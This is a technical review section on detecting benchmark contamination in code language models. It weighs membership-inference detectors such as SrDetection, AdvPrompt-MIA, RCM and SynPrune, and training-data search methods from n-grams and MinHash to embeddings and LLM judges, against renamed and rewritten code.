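In a better test, researchers would randomly choose which programs go into the training data, then run the detector on edited copies of both the included and the excluded programs. Nobody appears to have done this for near-copies of code, but there is a similar experiment on ordinary text.

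### What inexact copies add to memory

In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) generated 100-token passages and inserted each one ten times into the books they used to fine-tune CroissantLLM. In some runs all ten copies were identical, and in others nine of the ten each had some tokens replaced. They then tested how well a detector could tell the original passages from similar ones left out of the training data.

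| Copies in the training data | AUC for the original passage |
|---|---|
| One exact copy | 0.59 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| One exact copy and nine with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| One exact copy and nine with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |

If the altered copies had added nothing, the last two rows would have stayed at 0.59. Shilov and colleagues call this effect "mosaic memory" because the model builds its memory of a passage from overlapping pieces of different texts.

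*The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) extends the experiment to four models of roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters. A coin flip decided whether each passage and its altered copies went into the training data, so the included and excluded passages did not differ systematically. The researchers expressed the effect of an altered copy as a share of the effect of an exact one. For example, if nine altered copies raised the AUC as much as 5.85 exact copies would have, each altered copy counted as 0.65 of an exact copy.

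A copy was worth 0.60 to 0.65, depending on the model, when 10% of its tokens were replaced, and 0.13 to 0.19 when half were. The kind of edit also mattered. On GPT-Neo, the model used for the more detailed tests, a copy with one random token inserted after every 20 was still worth 0.83, but reversing the order of just 10% of token pairs reduced the value to about 0.53.

These results don't support the idea that models mainly memorise underlying meaning. The paraphrases that Shilov and colleagues generated with other language models were worth only 0.13 to 0.34, and those that shared more word sequences with the original were worth more. A copy with 15% of its tokens replaced at random, which distorts the meaning, was worth 0.43, more than any of the paraphrases. The experiments used small models and artificial prose, so the values may differ for code or larger models.

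Altered copies can also have a large effect when there are many of them. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a public training dataset whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. Passages with about 1,000 exact copies had, on average, around 4,000 more copies within 14 edits of the original. If a benchmark solution has been copied and lightly edited many times, the edited copies could contribute more to a model's memory of it than the exact ones.

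This also makes "non-member" harder to define. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* warns against defining membership by shared n-grams, because a model may reproduce a text word for word even when the text counts as a non-member under that definition.

### Why renaming does more damage

When Li and colleagues applied renaming only to the members, perplexity lost more than half of its margin over guessing on StarCoder2-7B. In the AST-PAC study, perplexity detected near-members as well as exact members on the same model. These results are compatible because the two kinds of edit leave very different amounts of the original text unchanged.

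Suppose training on a file raises its average log-probability from −0.8 to −0.7. A near-copy that shares 90% of its tokens with the training version keeps most of this gain and averages about −0.71. A programmer also wrote its new lines for a practical purpose, so they may be no harder to predict than the old ones. Renaming, however, changes tokens throughout the file, and artificial names can lower the average by more than the 0.1 that training added. In the earlier `add` example, renaming lowered it by 0.28.

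The experiments on prose give a rough idea of the trace a renamed copy leaves when it is in the training data. On GPT-Neo, a copy with 15% of its tokens replaced by plausible alternatives was worth 0.52 of an exact copy, and one with 50% replaced was worth 0.19. Ten of the 25 tokens in `sum_n` are names, so renaming everything replaces 40% of its tokens. If code behaved like this prose, a renamed `sum_n` would fall between those two values, but it might fall outside them because renaming changes each name consistently and leaves the program's structure intact. *How Do Semantically Equivalent Code Transformations Impact Membership Inference on LLMs for Code?* (Yang, Velasco and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments on code that fine-tuning on altered code weakened the detection signal without removing it.

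## Can rewriting code make detection more reliable?

Although rewriting can hide code from a detector, evaluators can also use it to improve detection. Some researchers compare a benchmark solution with equivalent versions of itself, on the theory that a model should predict a memorised solution unusually well in its exact published form. Others rewrite every snippet in a standard style before scoring it, to undo the effects of renaming and restructuring. Both approaches have raised detection scores in tests, but the gains look less secure because of how those tests treated code that the model had never seen.

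### Comparing a solution with its own variants

*SrDetection* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write ten variants of each benchmark sample. The model renames the functions and variables but leaves the logic and layout unchanged. It also generates new inputs for the worked examples in the problem description, and the original program is run on them to get the correct outputs. In one HumanEval problem, `has_close_elements` becomes `has_elements_nearby`, its parameter `numbers` becomes `list_of_numbers`, and the example list `[1.0, 2.0, 3.0]` becomes `[-1.0, 0.5]`.

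The evaluator then measures the tested model's perplexity on the original, x₀, and on every variant. The method flags the sample as leaked if the original has the lowest perplexity of all:

PPL(x₀) < min(PPL(x₁), …, PPL(x₁₀))

The neighbour score also compares a snippet with edited versions, but it uses their average, and its edits can change what the code does. The same is true of AST-PAC, the syntax-tree detector from Koohestani and colleagues. In SrDetection, the edits preserve behaviour and the original has to score better than every variant, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose a threshold or calibrate one on code known to be unseen.

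Another form of the method works on services that return only text. The evaluator gives the model the opening of the original code and each variant, then compares the model's continuations with the real ones. The score for each is the share of seven-token sequences in the real continuation that also appear in the model's. The method flags the sample if the original scores higher than every variant.

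### A controlled test

To know which samples a model had trained on, Li, Fan and colleagues split a set of problems from the APPS benchmark into two halves. They trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, on one half and held back the other. They mixed the code with five times as much web text, because code is usually a small part of a model's training data.

The reported score is the average of two F1 scores, one for the leaked samples and one for the clean samples. For the leaked samples, F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of leaked samples that the method finds). When the two groups are the same size, random guessing scores about 50 and flagging every sample scores about 33.

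| Passes over the training half | Qwen2.5-7B, using perplexity | LLaMA-3.1-8B, using perplexity | Qwen2.5-7B, output only | LLaMA-3.1-8B, output only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.8 | 70.0 | 53.0 | 49.6 |
| 3 | 88.5 | 81.9 | 66.0 | 62.8 |
| 5 | 90.5 | 84.1 | 81.9 | 78.5 |

After a single pass, which is closest to ordinary pretraining, the output-only version does little or no better than guessing. It becomes useful only after several passes, so it might detect a widely copied benchmark but would probably miss one that appeared in the training data once.

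When it could use perplexity, the method beat older detectors by an average of 21.5 points, but this comparison is unfair to them. The older detectors needed thresholds, and the chosen thresholds often put almost every sample on the same side. After one pass on Qwen2.5-7B, for example, raw perplexity had an F1 of 34.9, close to the score for flagging everything. A better threshold might have raised that score a lot, so comparing AUCs would have been fairer.

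### False alarms from natural names

Although SrDetection has no explicit threshold, the number of variants has a similar effect. Suppose the model has never seen a sample, and the original and its variants are interchangeable, so that each is equally likely to have the lowest perplexity. With n variants there are n + 1 versions, so the chance of a false alarm is

1 / (n + 1)

With ten variants, the false-alarm rate is 1/11, or about 9%, so a clean benchmark of 1,000 problems would produce about 91 false alarms. Lowering the rate to 1% would take 99 variants of every problem.

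But the versions may not be interchangeable. Programmers usually pick names that suit the code, and a language model asked for ten alternatives will soon run out of obvious ones. The original may then be the easiest version for any competent model, even if it has never seen the code. Nik Khah's experiment found a similar effect in novels.

Even a moderate advantage of this kind produces many false alarms. Suppose the model has memorised nothing, and the average log-probabilities of the eleven versions vary independently, following normal distributions with the same spread. If the original's names give it an average advantage of one standard deviation, it will have the highest average log-probability 32% of the time. An advantage of two standard deviations raises this to 66%.

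In an example that Li, Fan and colleagues present as a success, the original function, `shipWithinDays`, has a perplexity of 1.71, and its ten variants range from 2.03 to 2.76. The model had trained on the original, so the method was right to report contamination. But one variant renames the function to `getMinimumDaysForShipping`, `left` to `left_limit` and `mid` to `mid_range`. These names are longer and less usual for this kind of search, so the original might have been the easiest version for the model to predict even without that training.

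The controlled test was poorly suited to finding this problem. Before training, Li, Fan and colleagues discarded every sample whose original was already easier than all its variants. They wanted to remove problems the models might have seen, but this also removed unseen problems with particularly natural names. The false alarm rate on the remaining samples was therefore zero at the start. The filter probably removed a large part of the benchmark, since the rule flags 70.0% of APPS for the released version of Qwen2.5-7B and 48.5% for that of LLaMA-3.1-8B.

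The method still raised false alarms during training. One can estimate their rate from the accuracy, precision and recall that Li, Fan and colleagues report. After five passes, it found more than 99% of the leaked samples on LLaMA-3.1-8B but also flagged about 31% of the held-out ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, it found about 98% of the leaked samples and flagged about 17% of the held-out ones. Training on half of APPS may have made the models more familiar with the benchmark's general style, which would make the held-out originals easier too.

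At the LLaMA-3.1-8B rates, if a tenth of a benchmark's problems had leaked, nearly three-quarters of the flags would be wrong.

### Flagging a benchmark that did not exist yet

Li, Fan and colleagues also applied the perplexity version of the method to 15 released models. The table shows the percentage of each benchmark that the method flags for six of them.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | APPS | BigCodeBench |
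|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B | 6.7 | 5.7 | 41.3 | 68.2 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 9.1 | 7.1 | 44.0 | 68.5 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 9.8 | 9.4 | 54.5 | 64.9 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 15.8 | 3.4 | 32.7 | 90.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 30.5 | 5.3 | 48.5 | 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.7 | 8.5 | 70.0 | 92.9 |

Li, Fan and colleagues interpret the BigCodeBench results as possible leakage that searches for overlapping text would miss. For the StarCoder2 models, the dates rule out exposure to the published benchmark. SiliconANGLE's *StarCoder2 AI code generator released with support for 619 programming languages* (2024) reported their release on 28 February 2024. BigCodeBench came out almost four months later, on 18 June 2024, according to its project notes on Ecosyste.ms. The method also flags 90% of BigCodeBench for CodeLlama-7B, even though that model dates from 2023.

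Some BigCodeBench tasks may draw on older public code that the models had seen. But the method is supposed to respond to the exact published form, so reused fragments would have to be very common to explain rates of 65% to 90%. Natural names are a simpler explanation, since the two-standard-deviation advantage in the illustration already produces a rate of 66%.

The other benchmarks also suggest that the rate depends on how a benchmark's code was written. On HumanEval, the rates for StarCoder2 are close to the 9% expected by chance. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the rate for the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B is only 1.1%. Leakage can't push the rate below chance, so the MBPP originals were probably less natural than their replacements.

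The high APPS rates are harder to interpret. *Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts* reports that a search of The Stack v2, the main source of StarCoder2's training data, found no exact copies of the code samples from HumanEval or APPS. Yet SrDetection flags 44% of APPS for StarCoder2-7B. These may also be false alarms, but the search would have missed edited copies. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) also mentions other code-related datasets in the training mix, and these could have included APPS problems.

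Comparing models on the same benchmark is more informative than looking at a single rate. The method flags 9.1% of HumanEval for StarCoder2-7B and 70.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, even though the benchmark's original names are the same for both. Natural names alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap, although a stronger model may also be better at predicting the names a programmer would choose. The gap is reasonable evidence that Qwen2.5-7B had more exposure to HumanEval, but it can't show which problems the model had seen.

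### If the training copy had different names

SrDetection assumes that the model trained on the published version of a solution. Suppose instead that it trained only on a GitHub copy with renamed variables. When the evaluator tests the published version against ten new variants, none of the eleven versions exactly matches the training text.

A model trained on a renamed copy may still learn something from it, such as the order of its statements or the wording of its comments. But the original and its variants share these features, so the model assigns all of them higher probability. For example, if training on an exact copy raises the average log-probability of the original by 0.10 and that of each variant by 0.03, the original gains an advantage of 0.07. Training on a renamed copy might raise the original and all ten variants by 0.03, which would give the original no advantage.

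The comparison therefore cancels out the part of the model's memory that survives renaming. The method should flag such a sample about as often as one the model had never seen, which is 9% of the time if the versions are interchangeable. If a variant happens to use the same names as the training copy, it would have an advantage over the original, making a flag less likely.

So SrDetection applies something close to the verbatim rule, even though it uses equivalent code. An evaluator might accept this if they want to know whether a model was trained on the published text, but it is a serious gap for anyone who counts renamed solutions as contamination.

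### Watching how completions change

*Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts* introduces AdvPrompt-MIA, which makes harmless edits to the opening of a function and checks how much the model's continuation changes. Its developers expect the continuation to stay close to the function's real code if the model has memorised it, and to vary more if it hasn't. Unlike SrDetection, it doesn't require the original to be the easiest version.

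The 11 variants come from five kinds of edit, which change names or add unused variables, debugging print statements, `if` branches that can never run, or loops that can never run. A small neural network learns to detect contamination from 27 numbers, made up of the similarity and perplexity measurements and their averages and standard deviations. Leaving out the standard deviation of the similarities reduced accuracy the most, which fits the idea that stability matters.

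In its developers' own tests on CodeLlama-7B, the method had an AUC of 0.97 for HumanEval and 0.95 for APPS. On four other models, its AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.95 for HumanEval and from 0.81 to 0.91 for APPS. But when Li and colleagues tested the method on the Python functions in CodeSnitch, its average AUC was 0.565, below the 0.612 for plain perplexity.

The AdvPrompt-MIA test used members on which each model had been fine-tuned for five passes, whereas the CodeSnitch members were a tiny part of the models' pretraining data. The AdvPrompt-MIA test also assumed that the tester already knew 20% of the members and could train the classifier on them. When the tester knew only 5%, the AUC on APPS fell to 0.79. The AdvPrompt-MIA paper describes extending the method to pretraining data as important but difficult.

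Fine-tuning doesn't fully explain the results, because plain perplexity scored only 0.48 and 0.58 in the developers' test. The edits therefore seem to add useful evidence when a model has trained on the same code repeatedly. For APPS, the members all came from the benchmark's training portion and the non-members from its test portion, so a trained classifier could also have learned differences between the two portions. The HumanEval split was random, so this can't explain that result, but there were only 82 problems on each side.

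One CodeSnitch result looks promising for short benchmark solutions. On StarCoder2-7B, AdvPrompt-MIA's AUC was 0.833 for functions averaging 150 tokens, compared with 0.536 for perplexity. At 250 tokens, AdvPrompt-MIA's AUC dropped to 0.559, and Li and colleagues don't explain why. A classifier trained on labelled CodeSnitch functions could also pick up differences between old and new code, so the 0.833 result needs confirmation on groups of functions from the same period.

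A naturalness-based detector from 2025 tries to correct for predictable code. It estimates how difficult a piece of code is for completion models in general, then trains a classifier on this estimate and on how well the tested model completes the code. A good completion of difficult code is stronger evidence of exposure than a good completion of easy code. This addresses the weakness in SrDetection, but the classifier needs reliable labels for which code was in the tested model's training data. Its developers tested it on two models they had trained themselves and on ChatGPT and Claude, whose training data is secret, so they could be certain of the labels only for their own models.

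### Rewriting code in a standard style

Li and colleagues developed a different remedy, Reverse Code Mutation (RCM), to recover the accuracy that detectors lose when someone has altered the code. RCM rewrites a snippet in two stages before the detector scores it, and it works with any detector.

In the first stage, the language model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B makes the code more readable by following common style conventions. It fixes indentation and spacing and replaces unusual names with clearer ones. For example, if a renamed version of `sum_n` uses the variables `s` and `j`, the model might change them to `total` and `i`. The renamed code doesn't contain the original names, so the goal is to produce names that programmers commonly use.

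In the second stage, fixed rules reverse the statement substitutions, for example by turning `not (not ready)` into `ready`. These rules target the same patterns that Li and colleagues used to alter the code, so they could work well on their code but fail on other people's edits.

The main test altered 300 member functions and left 300 non-members unchanged. RCM then rewrote both groups. The table gives average AUCs for CodeLlama-7B, DeepSeekCoder-1.3B and StarCoder2-3B, with only the first stage of RCM applied. In the "substituted" row, 30% of the lines had changed.

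| Members | Perplexity, no RCM | Perplexity, RCM | ReCaLL, no RCM | ReCaLL, RCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.595 | 0.618 | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| Reformatted | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.765 | 0.757 |
| Renamed | 0.510 | 0.591 | 0.728 | 0.721 |
| Substituted | 0.492 | 0.599 | 0.567 | 0.675 |
| Combined | 0.449 | 0.573 | 0.508 | 0.636 |

Perplexity improves in every row, most on heavily altered code, while ReCaLL improves only when statements have changed. Adding the second stage never changes an AUC by more than 0.002, so nearly all of the benefit comes from the language model. This removes the concern that RCM works only because its rules match the alterations. A model asked for readable code would probably delete a pointless `== True` without a rule for it.

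RCM makes ReCaLL worse on unaltered code. Li and colleagues estimate the loss at 0.047, slightly more than the average in the table. The loss matters because an evaluator rarely knows whether the code differs from the training copy. Using RCM on everything protects against heavy edits but reduces accuracy somewhat on exact copies.

### Restored code or a fairer comparison?

RCM can improve detection on altered code without recovering the model's memory of the original. Much of perplexity's drop in performance under one-sided renaming came from comparing altered members with unaltered non-members. RCM rewrites both groups in one style, which removes much of this mismatch even if the rewritten members are no closer to the training text.

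The results for unaltered code partly support this reading. Perplexity's average AUC rises from 0.595 to 0.618 even though there is no alteration to undo, so standardising the style must affect the comparison in some other way, perhaps by removing differences that had obscured the gap between old and new code.

A fairer test alters both groups in the same way before applying RCM. Li and colleagues did this with python-minifier, the external tool from their earlier two-sided test.

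| Model and detector | Original code | After the minifier | After the minifier and RCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B, perplexity | 0.636 | 0.615 | 0.634 |
| CodeLlama-7B, ReCaLL | 0.810 | 0.738 | 0.796 |
| StarCoder2-3B, perplexity | 0.582 | 0.600 | 0.595 |
| StarCoder2-3B, ReCaLL | 0.799 | 0.741 | 0.779 |

RCM recovers between 0.04 and 0.06 for ReCaLL, which is most of what it had lost. Perplexity gains 0.019 on one model and loses 0.005 on the other. These changes are much smaller than perplexity's gain of 0.124 on the combined alteration, though the minifier also harms detection less. Since both groups went through the same steps, ReCaLL's recovery is better evidence that standardising helps. It still doesn't show that ReCaLL is detecting memorisation, because ReCaLL may be responding to the age of the code.

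RCM is also limited because the evaluator can standardise the code given to the detector but not the copy the model trained on, and better rewriting cannot change this. Standardising the published solution may bring it closer to that copy if the copy had ordinary names, but could move it further away if someone had given the copy strange names.

A language model used to rewrite code may change what the program does, so the evaluator should run the benchmark's tests on the result. The rewriting model may also have been trained on the benchmark, and could reproduce the published solution from memory when asked to tidy a disguised one. That would help detection if the tested model had trained on the published version. But the rewriting model could also make an unrelated solution to the same task more like the published code and cause a false alarm.

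### Leaving out tokens that syntax dictates

A detector can ignore the parts of code that reveal little about where the code came from, instead of rewriting it. SynPrune, from Li, Chen and colleagues, leaves out tokens that Python's grammar requires or makes very likely. It identifies them with 47 rules compiled from the language's official documentation, such as one that matches an opening bracket with its closing bracket. It then averages the surprise of the remaining tokens.

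In the earlier `add` example, the rules would remove the comma and the `):` after the parameters. The average surprise (the average log-probability with its sign reversed) rises from 0.788 to 0.952 because the removed tokens were easy to predict. Min-K% also leaves out easy tokens, but it chooses them by probability. SynPrune would keep the final `b`, however predictable, because the grammar allows other names there.

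On four older models, with equal numbers of members and non-members, SynPrune's AUC ranged from 0.597 to 0.613, while perplexity's ranged from 0.333 to 0.437. SynPrune's published rule labels code as a member when its remaining tokens are *more* surprising than a threshold, which is the opposite of the usual perplexity rule. Reversing the perplexity scores would give an average AUC of 0.603, almost the same as SynPrune's 0.605. If the experiments followed the published rule, the change of direction could account for nearly all of SynPrune's apparent improvement over perplexity.

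The reversed direction may work because the members are shorter, which tends to make them more surprising per token. Consistent with this, SynPrune on Pythia-2.8B missed 2.1% of members with up to 55 tokens but 75.1% of longer ones.

Li, Chen and colleagues also switched off each category of rules in turn, which lowered the average AUC by about 4 to 6 points in the balanced test. This suggests that the choice of tokens matters, but it is hard to explain why switching off the rules for single statements, such as imports, lowered the average by 3.8 points when those rules cover only 321 of the roughly 248,000 tokens. A test on members and non-members of similar length would show whether removing predictable syntax helps at all.

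SynPrune is also unlikely to help with renamed code, because names make up a larger share of the tokens it keeps than of the original code. In the earlier example, renaming `add`, `a` and `b` to `plus`, `x` and `y` raised the average surprise by 0.28 across the whole line, and by 0.36 with the forced tokens removed.

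## Can a search of the training data find renamed and rewritten copies?

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) favours searching the training data over testing the model to find altered copies, because memorisation tests typically depend on matching strings and are unlikely to detect reworded text with the same meaning. A search also needs no unseen code for calibration. But a search that uses little compute misses many altered copies, and one that can recognise rewritten code needs too much compute to run on all the training data.

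| Method | What it compares | Clone types it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | A fingerprint of the whole text | Type 1 if the tool first removes layout and comments, Type 2 if it also standardises names and literals |
| N-gram overlap | Runs of consecutive tokens | Type 1, and Type 3 if a long enough run is unchanged |
| MinHash | The estimated share of n-grams in common | Type 1, and lightly edited Types 2 and 3 |
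| Clone detector | Standardised tokens or the program's syntax tree | Types 1 and 2, and part of Type 3 |
| Embeddings | Lists of numbers that represent the code | Types 1 to 3, and some of Type 4 |
| Language model as judge | The meaning of two programs or tasks | All four, if the pair reaches the judge |

### Hashes and n-grams

A hash function turns a text into a short value, called a hash, and identical texts get the same hash. Looking up a hash is fast even in a huge collection, but one extra space in the text changes the hash. Removing layout and comments before hashing solves this for Type-1 clones. For renamed copies, a tool can number the names in order of appearance, so that `sum_n(n)` and `add_up(limit)` both become `v1(v2)`. This still separates the original from the faulty version that adds `n` in place of `i`, whose `v3 += v2` differs from the original's `v3 += v4`. Because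 a hash covers the whole text, a solution inside a longer file won't match unless the tool first splits the file into functions.

N-gram search can find a solution inside a longer file. As Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, report, OpenAI treated a shared 13-gram as contamination for GPT-3 and a shared run of 50 characters for GPT-4. An n-gram survives an edit only if it contains no changed token. A stretch of g unchanged tokens therefore keeps

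max(0, g − n + 1)

of its n-grams. The original `sum_n` has 25 tokens, and so 16 10-grams. The variable `i` is the 10th, 14th, 20th and 21st token. Renaming it leaves unchanged stretches of 9, 3, 5 and 4 tokens, all too short to contain a 10-gram. Every match disappears, although 21 of the 25 tokens are the same. Adding the statement `print("Sum finished")` before the last line leaves stretches of 23 and 2 tokens, so 14 of the 16 10-grams survive. A 10-gram search would easily find this Type-3 clone, but miss a Type-2 clone with one new variable name.

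If the tool replaces every name and literal with a placeholder, the renamed copy matches completely again, but a lot of unrelated code matches too. For example, after this replacement, a factorial function with the same layout differs from `sum_n` in only one token, `*=` in place of `+=`, and shares nine 10-grams with it.

| Version compared with `sum_n` | 10-grams shared, out of 16 | 10-grams shared, with placeholders | Jaccard similarity of 2-grams, without placeholders |
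|---|---|---|---|
| One statement added | 14 | 14 | 0.79 |
| `total` renamed | 1 | 16 | 0.70 |
| `i` renamed | 0 | 16 | 0.53 |
| All names changed | 0 | 16 | 0.15 |
| Formula in place of the loop | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Factorial function | 0 | 9 | 0.61 |

Short, generic code causes false matches even without placeholders. *CIDR* (2026), a dataset of industrial source code, removed every file that shared a 13-token run with a benchmark solution. This removed 907 of 404,720 files, and 380 of those matched a single task, a common way of splitting a list in PHP. The paper describes most of the 907 as near-matches rather than copied solutions. *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026) found the same problem with task titles. In one part of its benchmark, all 46 questions that exactly matched the training data were generic titles of at most 12 words, such as "Copy an array".

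Requiring more than one shared n-gram reduces these errors. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) divides the number of 13-grams that a benchmark item shares with a training sample by the total number in the item. The length of the training sample doesn't affect this ratio. With 10-grams and placeholders, the renamed `sum_n` would score 1 and the factorial function 9/16, or 0.56, so a threshold of 0.8 would separate them.

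### Near-duplicate search with MinHash

MinHash estimates the Jaccard similarity of two texts without comparing all their n-grams. It applies a random hash function to every n-gram in a text and keeps the smallest result. The chance that two texts have the same smallest result equals their Jaccard similarity J, so repeating this with many hash functions gives an estimate of J.

Comparing every pair of texts would still take too long, so tools usually add locality-sensitive hashing, or LSH. They divide each text's results into b bands of r values and compare only texts that agree on at least one whole band. A pair passes this filter with probability

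1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ

With 20 bands of five values, a pair with a similarity of 0.8 passes more than 99.9% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a pair with a similarity of 0.2.

Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025), in *LessLeak-Bench*, used this method with 2-grams and a similarity threshold of 0.7. In the example above, that threshold would accept the copy with an added statement but reject the one with `i` renamed. The factorial function, at 0.61, is closer to the original than that renamed copy is. (The exact values depend on how a tool splits code into tokens.)

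MinHash also has trouble finding short functions in long files, because the rest of the file lowers the Jaccard similarity. For this reason, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) rejected whole-document comparison in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*.

### Clone detectors

Clone detectors are designed to find copied and edited code. Some compare standardised tokens, and others parse each program and compare the syntax trees. They can process fairly large collections. In *How secure is AI-generated Code*, Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2024) ran a detector called NiCad on 331,000 C programs written by language models. They removed Type-1 and Type-2 clones, and Type-3 clones that differed by up to 10%, which left 310,531 programs.

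Pretraining data is much larger. Riddell and colleagues wanted to use Dolos, a plagiarism detector that compares syntax trees and ignores names. They estimated that using it to search only the Python files in The Stack for solutions to one benchmark, MBPP, would take 520,000 hours of processor time, or about 59 years on one processor.

They therefore searched in two steps. They first moved a window through the files one character at a time and counted the single-character changes needed to turn each passage into the reference solution (the edit distance). They then ran Dolos on the 500 closest passages for each problem. The final score was the higher of the two similarities, on a scale from 0 to 100.

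The two measures detected different copies. One MBPP task is to check whether all the items in a list are different, and the reference solution is called `test_distinct(data)`. The Stack contains a function called `is_simple(graph)` with the same structure, which scored 79 for text similarity and 93 with Dolos. It returns 1.0 where the reference returns `True`, but Python treats these as equal, so it would pass a test that compares the two values. For another task, the search found a nearly complete solution that someone had commented out. Its text similarity was 91, but its Dolos score was 0 because Dolos ignores comments. A model can learn from commented-out code like any other text, so a search that removes comments can miss a complete answer.

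This approach can miss copies because Dolos only checks passages that first pass the text comparison. If a programmer renames everything in a solution, 500 unrelated passages may look more similar to the original than the renamed copy does.

Clone detectors can also miss copies that someone has deliberately altered. *Are our clone detectors good enough?* (2023) tested six traditional detectors and three based on deep learning on pairs of Java functions. Before any alteration, the detectors found nearly all Type-1 and Type-2 clones. Replacing the names in one function of each pair with random strings reduced detection rates by an average of 51% for the traditional tools and 42% for the deep-learning tools. The effect varied widely between tools, and CCAligner, which converts tokens to symbols, lost only 11%. Inserting false branches reduced detection by 95% for the traditional tools and 52%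 for the deep-learning tools.

Renaming also created false matches. After one renaming tool was applied, ASTNN, a deep-learning clone detector, reported 130 of 1,488 unrelated pairs as clones, up from 6. These tests used tools designed to hide where code came from, which change code more heavily than the edits an evaluator would usually meet.

### Embeddings and the size of the search

An embedding model turns a piece of code into a list of numbers, called a vector, and gives similar code similar vectors. No particular token has to match, so embeddings can find both renamed and rewritten copies.

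Yang and colleagues tested whether a search could find rewritten copies, using 200 pairs built from HumanEval. Half the pairs matched a problem with a rephrased version, in which a language model had changed the names, style and implementation. The other half were random pairs. Two embedding models achieved F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.94 when the rephrased version was in Python, but only 0.44 and 0.77 when it was in C. A 10-gram search scored 0 in both cases, largely because the rephrasing procedure discarded any version that an overlap check could still detect.

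Random pairs of functions are easy to reject, but many functions in a real codebase are similar without being clones. Chochlov, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting and Combining Large Language Models for Scalable Code Clone Detection*, searched a large commercial codebase with embeddings. Only 39.7% of the pairs reported by the best single model were real clones, and combining two models raised this to 46.9%. An evaluator could use such a search to collect candidates, but not to count contaminated problems.

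The main advantage of embeddings is speed. A vector database organises the vectors so that search time grows roughly with the logarithm of the collection's size. Searching a billion snippets takes about 1.5 times as long as searching a million, compared with 1,000 times as long for a method that checks every snippet.

Gurioli and colleagues use a vector search to pick 100 candidates, then rank them with Winnowing, an older fingerprinting method used to detect plagiarism. Winnowing hashes overlapping five-character sequences and keeps the smallest hash in each group of four neighbouring hashes, so two texts that share at least eight consecutive characters after clean-up will share a fingerprint.

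They tested the methods on 100,000 snippets, using fragments that were sometimes partly renamed. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 100% if the true source always comes first and 50% if it always comes second.

| Fragment length in tokens | Winnowing | Embeddings | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20.4% | 5.5% | 10.5% |
| 30 | 68.3% | 53.8% | 68.9% |
| 60 | 84.2% | 81.2% | 89.6% |
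| 120 | 91.3% | 90.5% | 95.4% |

OLMoTrace, a tool that searches for long exact matches, reached only 44.3% on renamed fragments of 60 tokens. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that also occur in many other files, as in the n-gram example.

The renaming in this experiment was mild. The program considered only words of more than three characters that appeared at least three times in the fragment, and normally gave each a 20% chance of being replaced. In `sum_n`, only `total` would qualify. Raising the probability to 60% reduced the combined system's average score from 71.8% to 68.6%, but short and rarely used names still stayed the same. Gurioli and colleagues did not test Type-3 or Type-4 clones, and they estimated search times for billions of snippets by extrapolating from smaller collections.

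### A language model as judge

Yang and colleagues' LLM Decontaminator uses embeddings to find the training items closest to each benchmark problem. It then uses a strong language model to check whether each candidate is a rephrased version of the problem. On the 200 HumanEval pairs, its F1 was 0.995 for rephrased Python and 0.974 for C. With one candidate per problem, checking HumanEval takes only 164 calls to the language model, however large the training set is. But if the closest item is unrelated and the second closest is a copy, the search misses the copy.

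TRACER, from Di and colleagues, also uses embeddings and a language model, but it compares task descriptions and sorts pairs into the four categories introduced earlier. It has four stages:

1. A language model rewrites every task description in a standard form that states the goal, inputs, outputs and constraints. In a manual check of 480 rewritten descriptions, between 95% and 100% kept their meaning, depending on the model.
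2. An embedding model scores the similarity of each benchmark task and training task. TRACER labels pairs at 0.9 or above functionally identical and pairs at 0.6 or below unrelated. Only the pairs in between go to the next stage.
3. A language model assigns each remaining pair to a category.
4. A language model identifies trivial tasks, and TRACER leaves any pair that contains one out of the contamination count.

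Di and colleagues tested TRACER on their 540 labelled pairs, which came from three benchmarks and three fine-tuning datasets. With GPT-5 as the language model, TRACER's average F1 across the four categories was 0.91. It was lower with the other models, down to 0.72 for Qwen3-14B. To compare TRACER with older methods, they merged the four categories into two, counting every category except "unrelated" as contaminated.

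| Method | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACER | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Program similarity, adapted from Riddell and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Lexical search | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| LLM Decontaminator | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

Flagging all 540 pairs would have given an F1 of 0.66, slightly higher than any of the three older methods scored. This is partly because almost half the pairs were positive, a far higher share than in real data. Precision would matter more with real data, and the LLM Decontaminator had no false positives in this test.

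The definition of contamination also favours TRACER. Of the 265 positive pairs, 128 share only logic, and their tasks have different goals. The LLM Decontaminator looks for rephrased versions of the same problem, so it should reject such pairs. Its recall of 0.17 means it found about 45 pairs. Even if all 45 were among the 137 functionally or nearly identical pairs, it would have found only a third of those, for an F1 of about 0.5. The definition explains part of the gap, but the LLM Decontaminator also missed many close variants. If only the 29 functionally identical pairs counted as contamination, it might have found them all.

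The test can't measure how many copies the embedding stage misses in a full search. Di and colleagues sampled only pairs that the same embedding model had scored above 0.5 for similarity, so the sample excluded any rewritten task with a lower score.

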